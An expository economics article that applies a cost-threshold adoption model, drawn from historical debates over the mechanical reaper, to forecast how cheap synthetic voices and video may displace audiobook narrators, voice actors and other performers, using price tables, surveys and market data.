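# Forecasting creative job substitution from the falling cost of synthetic media

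## How a falling price could predict lost work

Synthetic media are speech, images or video that artificial intelligence (AI) software generates in place of recordings of people. Film distributors can use them to dub dialogue, advertisers to make presenters, and game studios to voice characters. This work has traditionally gone to voice actors, screen actors, models and extras, and to the crews who record them. As synthetic media spread, forecasters need to predict in which trades producers will stop hiring people, and when. The simplest method compares costs. If software can do a job for less than people charge, or soon will, a forecaster can try to estimate when producers who want to save money will switch.

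A producer may buy anything from a voice to a whole acted scene. A synthetic voice is generated speech. It may belong to nobody in particular, or it may come from voice cloning, which uses a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech in that voice. A synthetic face is an on-screen face that software has generated or altered. Visual dubbing, for instance, alters an actor's mouth to match speech in another language. A full synthetic performance combines voice, face and movement in a scene that nobody acted. A voice or likeness of an identifiable real performer is a digital replica, and the producer may have to pay for that performer's consent. An AI-generated character that copies no particular performer is a synthetic performer.

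### The threshold rule

A provider's list price covers the generated output and nothing else. The producer throws some attempts away, pays someone to edit and check the rest, may have to buy rights, and runs a risk of lawsuits or complaints. All of this together is the full cost. It can be set against the cost of hiring people for a whole job or for each finished minute, meaning one minute of released material. A producer who cares only about money adopts the synthetic version when

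p × n + E + q × L < H

Here p is the list price of generating the whole job once, and n is the number of attempts. E is the cost of editing, checking and rights. q is the chance of legal trouble or a complaint, and L is what it would cost, so q × L is the expected loss. H is the cost of hiring people. The cost threshold is where the left side drops below H.

To turn this into a forecast, suppose that the list price falls at a steady proportional rate. It then has a halving time, h, the time it takes to fall by half, and after t years it stands at

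p(t) = p₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

where p₀ is today's price. With a halving time of one year, a price of $8 becomes $4 after a year and $1 after three. Now write K for every cost except generation (K = E + q × L), put the falling price into the rule, and solve for the date:

t* = h × log₂[ p₀ × n / (H − K) ]

The bracketed term is today's cost of generation divided by the cost at which the producer would switch. The logarithm gives the number of halvings between the two. If the ratio is less than one, the cost has already fallen below the threshold. If K is as large as H, the formula gives no date, however fast the cost of generation falls.

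Holding n, K and H fixed is a simplification, because better software should reduce discarded attempts and editing as well as the price, and performers' fees can also change.

### An invented example

In this example, a 90-minute film costs $9,000 to dub with people. The dubbing software's list price is 50 cents a minute and each finished minute needs four attempts, so generation costs $180. Editing and checking cost $3,600, and the rights cost nothing extra. A serious complaint, such as one from an actor who recognises her own voice, would cost the distributor $60,000.

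At a 5 per cent chance of a complaint, the expected loss is $3,000 and the AI dub's full cost is $6,780, well below the cost of hiring actors. At 10 per cent, with the list price unchanged, the expected loss is $6,000 and the full cost is $9,780, so hiring actors is cheaper. Making generation free would save only $180, and at $9,600 the AI dub would still cost more than the actors. The two methods break even at an 8.7 per cent chance of a complaint when generation costs $180, and at 9 per cent when it is free, so a further fall in list price can change the decision only between those two figures. Cutting the cost of editing and checking by a third would save $1,200, enough to make the AI dub cheaper at a 10 per cent chance.

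An expected loss is an average, which suits a distributor with a large catalogue. Across a hundred such films, a 5 per cent risk means about five complaints, and the distributor can budget for them. A company with one film pays $3,780 without a complaint or $63,780 with one, so it may well hire the actors even though the rule favours the software.

The list price did matter earlier. Suppose generation for the same film once cost $9,600, and that cost halved every year while everything else stayed the same.

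| Chance of a complaint | Costs other than generation | Generation must fall below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,600 | $2,400 | 2 years |
| 8% | $8,400 | $600 | 4 years |
| 10% | $9,600 | no price is low enough | never |

A forecast like this can be much more sensitive to errors in the risk than to errors in the price. If generation costs twice as much at the start as assumed, the predicted date moves back by one halving time, which is a year here. If the risk is three percentage points higher than assumed, the wait doubles, and at 9 per cent or more there is no predicted date.

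### Substitution and output expansion

This comparison implies a lost job only if the distributor would otherwise have hired actors, and often it would not have. Using synthetic output is substitution when the producer would otherwise have hired a person, and output expansion when nobody would have made the work at human prices.

Whether an AI dub replaces actors depends on how much revenue the dub would bring in. Suppose the $6,780 AI dub would bring in $15,000 from a new market. The distributor could have paid actors $9,000 and still made money, so the AI dub has replaced their work. If the dub would bring in only $8,000, a human version would lose $1,000 and nobody would commission it. The AI version would still make $1,220, so the film would be released in a language it would not otherwise have reached, and no actor would lose a booking.

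Counts of synthetic minutes include both work that performers would otherwise have done and work that is only worth doing at the lower price. A forecaster who treats a million AI-dubbed minutes as a million minutes of lost acting will therefore overstate the loss, perhaps badly. Performers' own bookings and earnings are better evidence, although they also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Substitution still leaves some people working on the job, since much of the $3,600 for editing and checking pays wages, though probably not to actors.

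### Where the rule comes from

The economic historian Paul David worked out the threshold rule in 1966 to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick had demonstrated reapers in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. In their memoir *Paul A. David*, Guinnane and Wright (2023) describe how he set aside poor information and fear of risk as explanations for the delay. A reaper was a large fixed cost, so it made sense only for a farmer with enough grain to cut.

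Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, restates the model. In slightly different notation, the smallest acreage on which a reaper paid is

S = c / (m × w), where c = (d + 0.5r) × C

The top of the fraction, c, is the reaper's yearly cost to the farmer, which depends on the purchase price C, the rate of depreciation d and the rate of interest r. Interest is charged on half the purchase price because that is the machine's average value as it steadily wears out. The bottom is the yearly saving on each acre, where m is the days of labour the machine saves per acre and w is a harvest worker's daily wage. Above S acres, the saved wages exceed the machine's yearly cost.

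David put the threshold at about 46 acres of wheat at the start of the 1850s, according to an unsigned student paper, *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*. Between 1849 and 1853 the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's wheat acreage, which implies an average of about 25 acres. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres. Farms were growing as settlers cleared land, and the reaper was getting cheaper. Harvest wages were also rising, partly because railway builders were competing for the same workers (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). A forecast based only on the reaper's price would have left out the rise in wages.

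Even at the end, the average farm was 5 acres short of the threshold. But farms vary in size, and a falling threshold reaches the large ones first. Pomfret therefore assumes that the share of farms with reapers equals the share of farms larger than the threshold, S. Adoption is slow while only a few big farms qualify, speeds up as the threshold falls through the middle sizes, where farms are most numerous, and slows again when only the smallest are left.

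That produces the S-shaped curve familiar from many new technologies. Economists of the time explained the curve differently, supposing that a technique spreads like an infection as users tell non-users about it. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls that he wanted a model in which every farmer could know all about the reaper and still have good reason to wait. He also shows that different mechanisms can generate the same curve. This makes forecasting difficult, because the remaining producers will follow in time if ignorance is holding them back, but if their costs differ, they may not follow until those costs change.

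Pomfret tested the model on Ontario between 1850 and 1870, using the whole distribution of farm sizes instead of the average David had used, and his estimates followed the actual spread of reapers. He found that improvements in design, such as the self-raking reaper that needed one operator instead of two, mattered most. The growing scale of farming came second, and the prices of labour and machines, which David had ranked first, came last. Pomfret also found a critical region in which changes in price or farm size that had previously had little effect suddenly brought in many buyers.

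Pomfret had no figures for how often farmers expected a reaper to break down, so he left out repairs, as David had, and acknowledged that this made his thresholds too low. A forecaster who leaves complaints out of the cost of a dub makes the same kind of error. The neglected costs would have been even larger in Britain. Guinnane and Wright recount David's finding that many fields there needed drainage and a new layout before a reaper could work them, and that the whole investment would not have repaid a loan at 3.5 per cent before 1875.

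### Olmstead's reply

David had assumed that each farmer bought a reaper for his own fields. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, drew a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers. Joint buyers accounted for 24 per cent of the reapers in 1854 and 23 per cent in 1859, excluding cases where the second person was only guaranteeing the loan. Other owners worked for hire. Olmstead cites an 1849 advertisement in which McCormick claimed that many buyers had earned back the price in a single year by harvesting for their neighbours.

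Sharing seriously undermines the threshold calculation. With a threshold of 46 acres, a farmer with 25 acres of wheat should not buy a reaper, but two such neighbours, with 50 acres between them, should buy one together. As Rhodes puts Olmstead's point, the relevant acreage is all the grain that the machine cuts, whoever owns the field. Small farms then no longer explain a delay of twenty years. Olmstead attributed much of the eventual boom to improvements in the reaper, which was crude and unreliable in the 1830s but far better by the 1860s. He accused David of ignoring this progress. In 2003, David said that the original design had needed a significant improvement, which McCormick patented in 1845, before farmers with less wheat would buy it.

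Olmstead also doubted some of the inputs. An Illinois committee of the 1850s assumed that a reaper lasted five years, and one maker's credit terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29 per cent. With those two figures in David's formula, the yearly cost is 34.5 per cent of the purchase price, compared with 13 per cent for a machine that lasts ten years and is bought with a 6 per cent loan. Such corrections raise the threshold, while sharing a reaper makes it easier to reach.

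The direction of causation was also in question. According to an 1862 government report quoted by Olmstead, the reaper let farmers sow more because they no longer had to worry about finding extra hands at harvest. This extra grain was output expansion, and harvesting it by machine took no work from harvest workers, since farmers would otherwise have left the land unsown.

Later work has mostly supported Olmstead. Guinnane and Wright cite a 1995 study in which he and Paul Rhode counted many more small buyers and attributed the reaper's rapid spread to local markets and cooperation between farms. But the 1860 census still shows a clear link between a farm's acreage and its use of machinery. Sharing may also have varied from place to place. Pomfret found no evidence of it in Ontario, though he thought the case against it "far from proven".

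A distributor who buys generated speech by the minute is much like a farmer who hired a reaper by the acre. The provider has already paid the fixed cost of building the software, so a customer need not be large enough to justify that cost alone. The producer may also need a lawyer to read the performers' contracts and a checker who knows the target language, and these costs are harder to divide. They also vary widely between companies. David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, lists firms' commitments to their employees and their borrowing terms among the reasons they do not all adopt a new technique when it appears. Small distributors can still share such costs, as neighbours shared a reaper, by sending their films to one dubbing house with enough work to occupy the lawyer and the checker all year. If they do, a forecaster who calculates the threshold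 for each distributor separately will predict the switch too late.

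## Synthetic voices: price, quality and the audiobook market

The threshold rule is easy to try out on audiobooks because a narrated book needs one voice and no picture, and narrators usually charge by the finished hour. Companies have also sold generated speech for longer than generated video, so there is a longer record of its price.

### How text becomes speech

The software first rewrites the text as a person would say it, turning numbers, dates and abbreviations into words. It has to work out whether "1/2" is a fraction or a date, and how to pronounce an unusual surname. According to *Explaining AI narration* (Rijo, 2026), retail tools put these choices in a pronunciation editor.

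A neural network then produces the sound. WaveNet, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in September 2016, generated raw audio one sample after another, at tens of thousands of samples per second. Many newer systems take a shorter route. One network, a codec, compresses recorded speech into a sequence of numbered codes and can turn such codes back into audio. Another network learns from thousands of hours of transcribed recordings to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. If x is the text, s is a sample of somebody's voice and a₁, a₂ and so on are the codes, the network estimates

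P(a₁, …, a_T | x, s) = ∏ P(a_t | a₁, …, a_(t−1), x, s)

The right-hand side multiplies the probabilities of the codes, each given the text, the sample and all the codes before it. The software draws the codes one at a time from these probabilities, and the codec turns the finished sequence into sound. Because the draw is partly random, two runs on the same sentence give different readings, and the producer can discard one that stresses the wrong word. Discarded readings count toward n, the number of attempts in the threshold rule.

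To clone a voice, the software converts a short recording of the speaker into codes and predicts the codes that follow. In the training recordings, the same person nearly always speaks throughout a passage, so the most likely continuation is more speech in the same voice. VALL-E, a research system that Microsoft described in January 2023, did this from three seconds of audio after training on 60,000 hours of English speech. A provider can make a closer copy by training the network further on half an hour or more of the speaker's recordings. A few seconds may capture a speaker's pitch and accent, but probably not how she sounds when she whispers or is angry, so the network has to infer that from what it has learned from other people.

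### What an hour of speech costs

ACX, the audiobook production marketplace run by Amazon's Audible, has estimated industry rates at roughly $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering. Rijo takes both figures from an ACX blog post, according to which a finished hour is about 9,300 words. Minimum rates under agreements with SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, vary by publisher and are generally $200 to $300 per finished hour for the narrator alone.

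Freelance work can be much cheaper. In *AI“偷”走我的声音*, a Chinese newspaper article, 赖 and 张 (2026) interview Shen Anyu, who narrates short online videos. He started at 2 or 3 yuan per hundred characters and later charged about 10. At 250 characters a minute, his rate rose from about $50 to about $210 for an hour of narration.

Software companies also charge by the character. An hour of English narration has about 56,000 characters, counting six per word, including the space after it. The companies' published list prices convert to the following prices per hour.

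| Date | Service | Per million characters | Per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Google, WaveNet voices | $16 | $0.89 |
| July 2019 | Amazon Polly, neural voices | $16 | $0.89 |
| 2023 | ElevenLabs, $22 monthly plan | $220 | $12.28 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI, standard | $15 | $0.84 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI, high definition | $30 | $1.67 |
| 2025 | Google, Chirp 3 HD voices | $30 | $1.67 |

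The price of synthetic speech fell so little between Google's 2018 voices and OpenAI's standard voice in 2023 that, at that rate, it would take about 60 years to halve. This understates the technology's progress, because the later voice was much better and so a voice of fixed quality must have become cheaper. But buyers received most of the progress as better speech, and Google's newer voices cost nearly twice as much as its 2018 ones.

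The rate at which prices fall hardly matters to a forecaster, because generated speech already cost less than 0.25 per cent of the $400 human rate in 2018. Any further cut can save a publisher only a dollar or two an hour, or about $12 with ElevenLabs, which specialises in realistic and cloned voices.

If price had been the obstacle, publishers would have switched to synthetic narration in 2018. Google announced auto-narrated audiobooks only in December 2020, starting with 20 free public-domain titles. Apple followed in January 2023, and that November Amazon opened Virtual Voice, a tool for authors who publish through its Kindle store. Audible offered publishers more than 100 AI voices in May 2025. Spotify announced a narration tool a year later, as Hershberger (2026) reported in *Spotify’s Audiobooks Add-On Is Driving Real Sales*.

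Generating the audio is a small part of the full cost. Suppose a checker earns $40 an hour and needs three hours for each finished hour, to listen to the whole recording and regenerate faulty passages. Checking then costs $120, while five attempts at the 2018 price cost $4.45. The total of about $124 is still far below $400, so on these assumptions the AI version is much cheaper unless rights and complaints are expensive.

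Companies in the trade report smaller savings than this. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) summarises a Frankfurt Book Fair white paper for which the research firm Dosdoce.com surveyed 85 people at production studios, publishers and platforms. Vendors promise savings of 85 to 95 per cent, but respondents reported 20 per cent in their second year of using AI and 50 per cent in their third. The promised savings would reduce the $400 rate to between $20 and $60 an hour, while the reported savings would reduce it to $320 in the second year and $200 in the third.

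The white paper's explanation is that many companies use AI in only one or two stages of production. About 85 per cent of respondents use AI somewhere, but only 17 per cent of those users do so in more than six stages. A studio that cleans up a human recording with AI still pays the narrator, so the reported savings are a poor measure of what a fully synthetic book costs.

### Whether listeners can tell

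The traditional measure of quality is the mean opinion score, in which listeners rate the naturalness of short recordings from 1 to 5. In DeepMind's 2016 test of American English, WaveNet scored 4.21, compared with 3.86 for the best earlier system and 4.55 for real speech. These scores are hard to compare between studies because listeners adjust their standards to the other recordings they hear.

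Blind preference rankings avoid some of this. A listener hears two systems read the same sentence and picks the better one without knowing which is which. The organisers turn thousands of such choices into ratings like those of chess players, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and R_A and R_B are the two systems' ratings. A lead of 100 points means that listeners prefer the higher-rated system about 64 per cent of the time. Rankings of this kind usually compare software only with other software. They can show which system leads, but not whether it would satisfy someone used to a human narrator.

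Tests that mix real and synthetic voices more closely resemble the producer's decision. Lavan, Irvine, Rosi and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners 80 voices, half of them real. Listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices to be human. Synthetic voices that weren't copies of a specific person passed as human 41 per cent of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, also asked whether two recordings came from the same speaker. People matched a clone to its original about 80 per cent of the time, but recognised a synthetic voice as synthetic only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

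Coats (2026), in *Study*, reports a blind test in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners gave AI and human voiceovers nearly the same scores. Their reactions diverged once they learned which was which. In December 2024 the Audio Publishers Association, the US trade body, and its British counterpart issued guidelines that ask audiobook retailers to identify an AI voice in the narrator line. A blind score therefore probably overstates how well a labelled AI recording will sell.

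All of these tests use short recordings, so a system that passes every one may be ready for a radio announcement but still unsuitable for a novel. A 20-second clip contains about 50 words at audiobook speed. If a system mispronounced one word in a thousand, about 95 per cent of clips would contain no mistake, but a ten-hour book would contain about 93. Listeners also cannot tell from a clip whether a voice becomes monotonous by the sixth hour, whether a character sounds the same in chapter 30 as in chapter 2, or whether sarcastic lines sound sarcastic in context. Most clips are of neutral sentences, so acted emotion needs separate tests.

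### How much of the market AI narration has

Counts of AI-narrated books are rough. *The State of AI Audiobooks in 2025* puts the number at about 1,600 in 2023 and more than 40,000 in 2025, roughly 5 per cent of active titles. Apple and Spotify do not seem to publish a comparable count. Spotify's English catalogue had about 400,000 titles in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *Audiobook sales hit $2.43 billion in 2025* (2026), but that figure includes human-narrated books.

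AI-narrated audiobooks bring in very little money. They made up 0.03 per cent of US audiobook revenue in 2025, according to an Audio Publishers Association release reproduced in *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (Price, 2026). That is about $730,000, or $18 for each of the 40,000 titles, while the average for all 750,000 active titles is $3,240.

The two counts may not cover the same books. Publishers Weekly's *Audiobook Sales Rose 13% in 2024 to $2.2 Billion* (2025) says the revenue figures come from publishers such as Audible, Penguin Random House and HarperCollins, so they may miss some self-published titles. In *News Summary*, a report for the Alliance of Independent Authors, Holloway finds the 0.03 per cent figure "hard to believe".

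Listening time offers a rough check. *US Audiobook Sales Increased 9 Percent Last Year*, by Friedman, reports that Audible has announced more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI narration. According to PPC Land, 157 million Americans have ever listened to an audiobook. Of these, 63 per cent listened in the past year, to an average of 3.8 books each, which makes about 376 million books. If they spent only five hours on each book, they listened for about 113 billion minutes, and Audible's 50 million would be 0.04 per cent of that. Audible may have counted other countries or a period longer than a year, and people also listen to AI narration from other retailers. But even if the true amount were ten times as large, AI narration would account for less than half a per cent of American listening.

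More people have tried an AI-narrated book than these figures suggest. In the association's 2026 consumer survey, 16 per cent of audiobook listeners had heard one, which would be about 25 million people. Spread across that many people, Audible's total comes to two minutes of listening each. Perhaps most of them gave up quickly or listened elsewhere. Some may have turned to YouTube, which 45 per cent of listeners have used for audiobooks, many of them pirated.

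Willingness to try AI narration is also falling, from 77 per cent in 2023 to 70 per cent in 2025 and 61 per cent in 2026. The latest survey included about a thousand audiobook listeners, so the last drop is too large to be sampling error. A worldwide survey of 18,000 people, which Audible commissioned from the market researcher NielsenIQ, found that about half would try it. Interest was higher for fiction than for nonfiction in most countries, although publishers had expected nonfiction to come first. Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, describes this as a sign of eroding resistance, but he compares the result with publishers' assumptions, not with an earlier survey. He also points out that Audible has not explained its methods and that people who are open to AI narration may not buy it.

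### Whether these books would have had a narrator

At $400 an hour, a ten-hour book costs $4,000 to record with a human narrator. Virtual Voice is free to the author, who sets a price between $3.99 and $14.99 and receives 40 per cent. At the same royalty, the author of a human-narrated book would have to sell 667 copies at $14.99, or about 2,500 at $3.99, to recover the $4,000. A book that earned the AI-narrated average of $18 a year would not come close to recovering it. Even if the association had missed 99 per cent of the revenue, the average would be $1,800 a year, and few authors would risk $4,000 to earn that.

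Most of the AI-narrated catalogue therefore looks like output expansion. About one million audiobooks exist, against more than 40 million ebooks, according to figures Spotify gave in September 2026. Spanish has around 500 million native speakers but only about 50,000 audiobooks, according to Audible's *2025* (2025). Retailers have an interest in describing AI narration as additional, but these figures support that description. Google presented its tool as a way to test demand before paying a narrator, so a successful AI edition could lead to work for a human narrator.

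An average can hide some substitution, however. A few of these books may sell well enough to have justified hiring a narrator. ACX also lets narrators work for a share of the royalties instead of a fee, so an author without $4,000 could still find a person to read the book. Like the farmers who shared a reaper, these authors can get human narration even though a simple threshold would exclude them. Narrators who used to accept such offers may receive fewer now that authors can get a free synthetic narration within 72 hours.

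The growth of the catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks. Active titles in the US rose from 525,000 in 2024 to more than 750,000 in 2025, and Holloway attributes much of the increase to AI. But if only about 40,000 AI-narrated titles existed in 2025, they make up at most about a fifth of the 225,000 extra titles, even if all of them were new that year. Either people narrated most of the others or the AI count is far too low. Holloway also observes that revenue grew by 9 per cent and titles by 43 per cent, which means revenue per title fell by about 24 per cent. This is more worrying for narrators, because those paid in royalties can earn less even if they get as many bookings as before.

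The Swedish streaming service Storytel has a Voice Switcher that lets listeners replace the narrator in the middle of a book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Audible Expands Catalog with AI Narration and Translation Services* (2025). One option is an AI version of the actor Stefan Sauk's voice. Storytel defends the technology by saying it offers choice, shortens queues and turns titles into audiobooks that would not otherwise have become them, according to Fokus' *Vem är egentligen rösten?* (2026), while the Swedish performers' union Scen & Film warns that an actor's AI voice could become cheaper than hiring the actor.

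A narrator loses no work when listeners switch an existing recording to a synthetic voice, because the recording has already been made. But Storytel can learn from the switching how many listeners prefer a synthetic voice when a human one is available at no extra charge. If many did, the company would have less reason to pay for the next recording. Data on how often listeners switch, and for how long, would be a better guide to narrators' future bookings than a survey about willingness to use synthetic voices.

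Famous voices are different because the publisher must still pay for the speaker's consent. Michael Caine has allowed a company to clone his voice for an audiobook of *The Odyssey*, according to the Audio Publishers Association's *June 2026 News Roundup* (2026). The clone spares him days in a studio, but it may take work from a less famous narrator who would otherwise have read the book.

Contracts and platform rules also keep people employed. ACX still requires a human narrator unless it authorises an exception. In the Frankfurt white paper, half of the barriers to wider use were limits set by agents, publishers and authors. In early 2023, narrators discovered that a distribution agreement allowed Apple to train its models on their recordings. Apple and the distributor, Findaway Voices, agreed to stop the practice after talks with SAG-AFTRA.

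### What voice actors report

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US non-profit, surveys the profession each year. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) reports that the share who said they had lost work to AI rose from 14 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. That is about 183 of the 1,305 respondents in NAVA's *The State of Voiceover in 2025* (2025) and 290 of the 1,379 in its *The State of Voiceover in 2026* (2026). NAVA's press release, *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), also gives 21 per cent but describes the rise as six points, which implies an earlier figure of 15 per cent.

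NAVA recruited respondents through social media, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list, which grew from about 3,000 names to about 4,000 between the surveys. Actors chose whether to answer, and those who had lost a job to AI had more reason to do so. If the samples had been random, the margin of error on a seven-point rise would be about three points either way, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. That margin does not account for bias in who chose to answer.

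A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let s be the true share of voice actors who have lost work, and suppose they are r times as likely to respond as everyone else. The survey will then show

observed share = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

If the true share were 10 per cent in both years, the survey would show 14 per cent with r at about 1.5 and 21 per cent with r at about 2.4. Growing anger about AI could have raised r without any new loss of work. There is no evidence that it did, but the number of responses cannot rule it out. A larger survey that recruited people in the same way would have the same problem.

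The wording also limits what the figures can show. BriefGlance describes them as losses over the past year, but NAVA's *The State of Voiceover 2024 Voiceover Survey* (2024) asked whether respondents had "ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice". If NAVA kept that wording, the figures are running totals, which go up even when losses are slowing. An actor who lost one small job also counts the same as one who lost every client.

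Other errors push the estimate down. Actors can report only the losses they know about, and they may never hear about a part that a producer doesn't advertise. In NAVA's *The State of Voiceover 2026 Voiceover Survey* (2026), some respondents said that a client had told them about the replacement, while others said that work had stopped with little or no notice. People who have already left the profession are also less likely to see the survey. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 21 per cent.

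A few hundred working voice actors said they believe they have lost jobs this way and described how they found out. The survey gives no separate estimate for audiobooks, since respondents also work in advertising, corporate training and games. According to BriefGlance, clients choose AI for online courses, corporate training and independent games because it is cheap and fast. Nearly a third of respondents said someone had asked to license their voice for AI use, often for a single payment.

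In November 2023 a friend sent Shen Anyu, the Chinese video narrator, a film commentary in what sounded like his own voice, and he realised that someone had cloned it. More clones followed, his orders collapsed, and even his parents could not tell the copies from him. According to 赖 and 张, he can hear that a voice is his but struggles to prove it, and platforms sometimes restore videos after he has had them removed. Whoever uses such a clone pays neither his fee nor a licence and runs little risk of a penalty, so the cost side of the threshold rule is almost zero. A platform offered him a one-off sum for the rights to his voice. He was tempted, but his wife objected, and he turned it down because he expected the copies to take his remaining work.

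## Synthetic faces and video: price and quality

An hour of generated speech could cost less than a dollar in 2018. An hour of generated video cost $1,800 when Google first priced its Veo 2 model in early 2025, with only one attempt at each shot. The list price therefore matters far more for video than for narration, and video prices have also changed far more.

### What the software generates

Replacing a face is the easiest job, because a real person has already acted the scene. The method behind the first "deepfakes" of 2017 trains three networks on pictures of two people, A and B. An encoder, E, reduces a face to a list of numbers that capture its expression, angle and lighting. One decoder learns to rebuild A's face from such numbers, and another, D_B, learns to rebuild B's. To put B's face on A's performance, the software encodes each frame x of A and passes the result to B's decoder:

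x′ = D_B(E(x))

The new frame has B's features and A's expression. Newer tools need only a photograph or two of B. The producer still needs an actor to perform, a crew to film her, and someone to repair frames where a hand or hair crosses the face. If B is a real performer, the result is a digital replica.

Visual dubbing software matches an actor's lips to new speech. It blanks out the lower half of the face and generates a new mouth and jaw from the speech, using other frames of the same actor as a guide to the teeth and skin. Wav2Lip, a research system from 2020, trained the network that generates the face with a second network that could recognise mismatched sound and lips and penalised the errors. The screen actor's performance stays in the film. A dubbing actor may or may not lose work, since the studio can match the mouth to a human voice as easily as to a cloned one.

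Software can generate a video of a talking presenter from only a photograph or short recording and a speech track. The speech largely determines how the lips move, but not when the speaker blinks, nods or lifts a hand, so the software invents those movements. A fixed camera and a plain background make the rest of the scene simple to generate. A person still writes the script, and unless the presenter is a synthetic performer, a real person must provide the face. Google requires people to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before it creates their avatar, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*.

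A whole acted scene is the hardest, because there is no filmed performance to work from. Most systems first compress the video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, describe one, LTX-Video, that shrinks it by a factor of 192. In training, the software mixes a compressed video x₀ with random noise ε, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the noise level t and a text description c:

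x_t = a_t × x₀ + b_t × ε, minimising ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here a_t and b_t set the proportions of the mixture, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and decompresses what remains. In many systems the network compares every patch of every frame with every other patch, which helps keep details consistent throughout the clip, such as the colour of a coat. A clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. This is one reason clips are short and video costs so much more to generate than speech.

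Many models now generate dialogue and sound effects along with the picture. Producers can also control what appears by supplying reference material. MAGI-2, a model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, accepts up to 10 images, 5 videos and 5 audio files for a single clip, according to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). People still write the scene, plan the shots, choose between attempts and edit the result, but nobody has to act, light or film it.

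### List prices

Tech.co's *Google’s New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second* reported the first Veo price, and Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reported the later reduction. The August 2026 prices below come from Google's price page and invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026), a collection of vendors' official rates. The October prices come from *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* by the Chinese technology outlet 光锥智能 (2026). For November, Google's price comes from 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*, and Sand.ai's from 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026). Yuan prices are converted at about 7.1 to the dollar, and 720p and 1080p are picture heights in pixels.

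| Date | Model and company | Output | List price per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Veo 2, Google | silent | $0.50 |
| September 2025 | Veo 3, Google | with sound | $0.40, down from $0.75 |
| Early 2026 | Grok Imagine 1.0, xAI | 720p | $0.07 |
| March 2026 | Veo 3.1 Lite, Google | 720p | $0.05 |
| August 2026 | Veo 3.1, Google | 720p or 1080p | $0.40 |
| August 2026 | Grok Imagine 1.5, xAI | up to 1080p | $0.08 |
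| August 2026 | P-Video, Pruna | 720p | $0.02 |
| August 2026 | Seedance 2.0, ByteDance | 720p | $0.14 |
| October 2026 | Seedance 2.5, ByteDance | 720p | $0.21 |
| October 2026 | Kling, Kuaishou | 720p | $0.13 |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Google | 720p | $0.07 |
| November 2026 | MAGI-2, Sand.ai | 1080p | $0.07 |

The Grok Imagine 1.0 price is converted from the $4.20 a minute given in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The Seedance prices are also converted, because ByteDance charges by the token. It calculates the number of tokens by multiplying a video's width, height and number of frames, then dividing by 1,024, so a second of 720p video at 24 frames a second uses 21,600 tokens. A million tokens cost 46 yuan for Seedance 2.0 and 70 yuan for Seedance 2.5, an increase of about 50%.

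Converting prices per token into prices per second explains some of the disagreement in the press about how much cheaper MAGI-2 is than Seedance 2.5. 界面 puts MAGI-2 at a tenth of Seedance 2.5's price, while 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) puts it at less than a sixth. At 70 yuan per million tokens, Seedance 2.5 would cost 3.4 yuan per second of 1080p video, which fits 自由時報's figure. 界面's figure implies 5 yuan per second, perhaps because ByteDance charges more per token at the higher resolution.

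Introductory offers are also easy to mistake for the going rate. Vidu Q4, another Chinese model, launched in October with prices advertised "from" 0.09 yuan (just over 1 cent) a second, but developers paid about 0.6 yuan (8 cents) a second to animate an image at 720p.

### How fast the price is falling

Google's cheapest price fell from $0.50 in February 2025 to $0.05 in March 2026. With the halving formula turned round, the halving time is

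h = 13 months / log₂(0.50 / 0.05) = 3.9 months

This calculation compares the only model Google sold at the start with the lightest of the three it sold at the end. Other comparisons give very different results.

| What is compared | First price | Later price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cheapest model | $0.50, February 2025 | $0.05, March 2026 | 4 months |
| Google's best model | $0.50, February 2025 | $0.40, March 2026 | 40 months |
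| Veo 2 itself | $0.50, February 2025 | $0.35, August 2026 | 35 months |
| Cheapest model found from any company | $0.05, September 2024 | $0.02, August 2026 | 17 months |

The last row starts with Gen-3 Alpha Turbo, which the American company Runway was already selling to developers for 5 cents a second before Google set a price for Veo 2. Part of the tenfold fall in Google's price therefore came from Google entering the cheap end of the market, where others were already selling.

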